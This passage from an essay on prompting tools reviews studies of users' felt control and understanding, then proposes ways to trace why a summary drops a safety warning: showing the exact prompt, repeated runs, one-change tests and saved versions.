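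Other evidence also suggests that people aren't so easily fooled. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it really improved their chances. But Hsu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people judged an "emotion meter" for writing to be accurate although its readings were random. The meter is closer to a prompting tool than a Twitter feed is, because users also find it hard to verify warmth and formality, though they can check length much more easily.

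Perceived control was 2.17 points higher with Malleable Prompting than with chat. The one-point placebo effect from the 2018 study would explain less than half of that rise, and the effect from the 2025 study would explain almost none of it. Both studies measured satisfaction with a feed, so the comparison is loose, but a placebo effect probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

### Feeling that one understands

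People tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain or apply it, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for this illusion in users of a program that predicts whether borrowers will fall behind on their loans. The program was an ordinary statistical model, not a language model. Its display shaded each fact about a borrower red or blue according to its Shapley value, a measure of how far that fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk.

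In the larger of two studies, 107 people rated their understanding after each stage:

| Stage | Average rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the program works | 4.61 |
| Predicting its results in eight new questions | 4.63 |
| Seeing how many predictions were right | 3.64 |

Participants got an average of 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with 1.86 for guessing. The study shows that they were overconfident, but it doesn't show that the explanations were useless, because the test was hard (most questions had five possible answers) and everyone who took it had seen the explanations. Their confidence didn't fall until they saw the results of the test.

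*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found something similar with a language model. Twenty-eight people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from having a second look. A few people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that didn't affect the model's answer.

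How well people feel they understand something sometimes matches how well they do on a test of it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that people who felt they understood the code they had written with AI did better on questions about it. They could still all have been somewhat overconfident, but the correlation means that their ratings carry some information about their actual understanding. Explanations can also improve tested understanding without a significant effect on how much people feel they understand. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites a case of this with a simple, transparent model.

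Unlike the people in these experiments, users of prompting tools see a result every time they change something. That should correct false beliefs, as the test results did for Chromik's participants. However, those participants had committed to a prediction before seeing the results. Someone who moves a slider and then reads the new text can easily feel that they expected it. The high ratings for understanding in the Malleable Prompting study could therefore reflect real knowledge or an illusion.

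### Is a chat box any better?

A plain chat box hides at least as much. The landlord could have typed "shorter, please" and lost the warning in the same way. A chat service has its own system prompt, may rewrite requests, and shows one answer at a time. She may never see a separate list of the key points. In a long conversation, any earlier request might also have caused the omission. A chat box also has no exact setting for her to return to.

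Good tools also expose failures that chat users miss. Two of the people who used ChainForge for real work learned from it that the models weren't reliable enough for their tasks. With a slider, the landlord can compare two exact settings while everything else stays fixed. Software could run the comparison for her and report that the warning is missing in eight summaries out of ten. Automating this matters because people don't usually make such comparisons by hand, as the RELIC participants made clear.

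A tool with a slider, a template and two steps has more parts that can go wrong than the same model with a text box. It makes the cause of a failure easier to find only if the user can inspect each part and change it separately. Many tools could allow this with little extra work, because their software already assembles the prompt text, stores the settings and passes the output of one step to the next.

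### Finding the cause

The simplest remedy is a button that shows the exact text sent to the model at each step, with the tool's additions marked. In the landlord's case, this would reveal the limit of four points. Some sliders change token probabilities or activations instead of the text, so the display has to include those settings too. The provider's system prompt may stay hidden. In a survey by Neumann and colleagues, 73% of respondents accepted security risks as a valid argument against publishing system prompts. About a quarter wanted the full text, and slightly fewer preferred a summary. A summary is quicker to read but could leave out the one line that matters, as the landlord's did.

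Repeated runs have the firmest support because their benefit follows from basic statistics, but the number needed varies. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered two survey questions in the role of particular respondents, ten times for each respondent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.77 on one and 0.60 on the other. A few runs may be enough for a model as consistent as the first two, but rare failures take many more to detect. If the warning goes missing 5% of the time, ten runs have a 60% chance of showing no failure, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 59 runs. The tool also has to call the model each time instead of returning a stored answer.

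Changing one thing at a time is the standard way to separate causes, and testing a chain step by step does this for the earlier step. This method can mislead when two causes interact, as the slider and the hidden limit do. If the landlord tested the limit only at setting 3, she would find that deleting it made no difference. She should therefore test each possible cause under the conditions in which the failure occurred, and on the same manuals, because different manuals can lose their warnings while the average over many manuals stays the same.

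Saved versions make these comparisons possible later. A useful version includes the model's name, the date, the settings and the hidden text as well as the user's words. Grok's public edit history lets outsiders see which lines changed and when. But xAI changed several lines within a week, so the history only narrows down the possible causes of a change in behaviour. To identify the right one, someone would still have to rerun the old and new versions. Malleable Prompting let users return to earlier versions, but the study tested this feature together with the rest of the interface, so the feature's separate effect is unknown.

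A tool could also occasionally ask the landlord, before she moves the slider, whether she expects every warning to survive, and then show her how often they all did over ten runs. The loan study suggests that this would make her more realistic about what she understands, though it doesn't show that her predictions would improve.

She can prevent the harm without finding the cause. Software can copy the safety warnings from the manual word for word and attach them to every summary, so the warnings don't depend on the slider, the template or the model.
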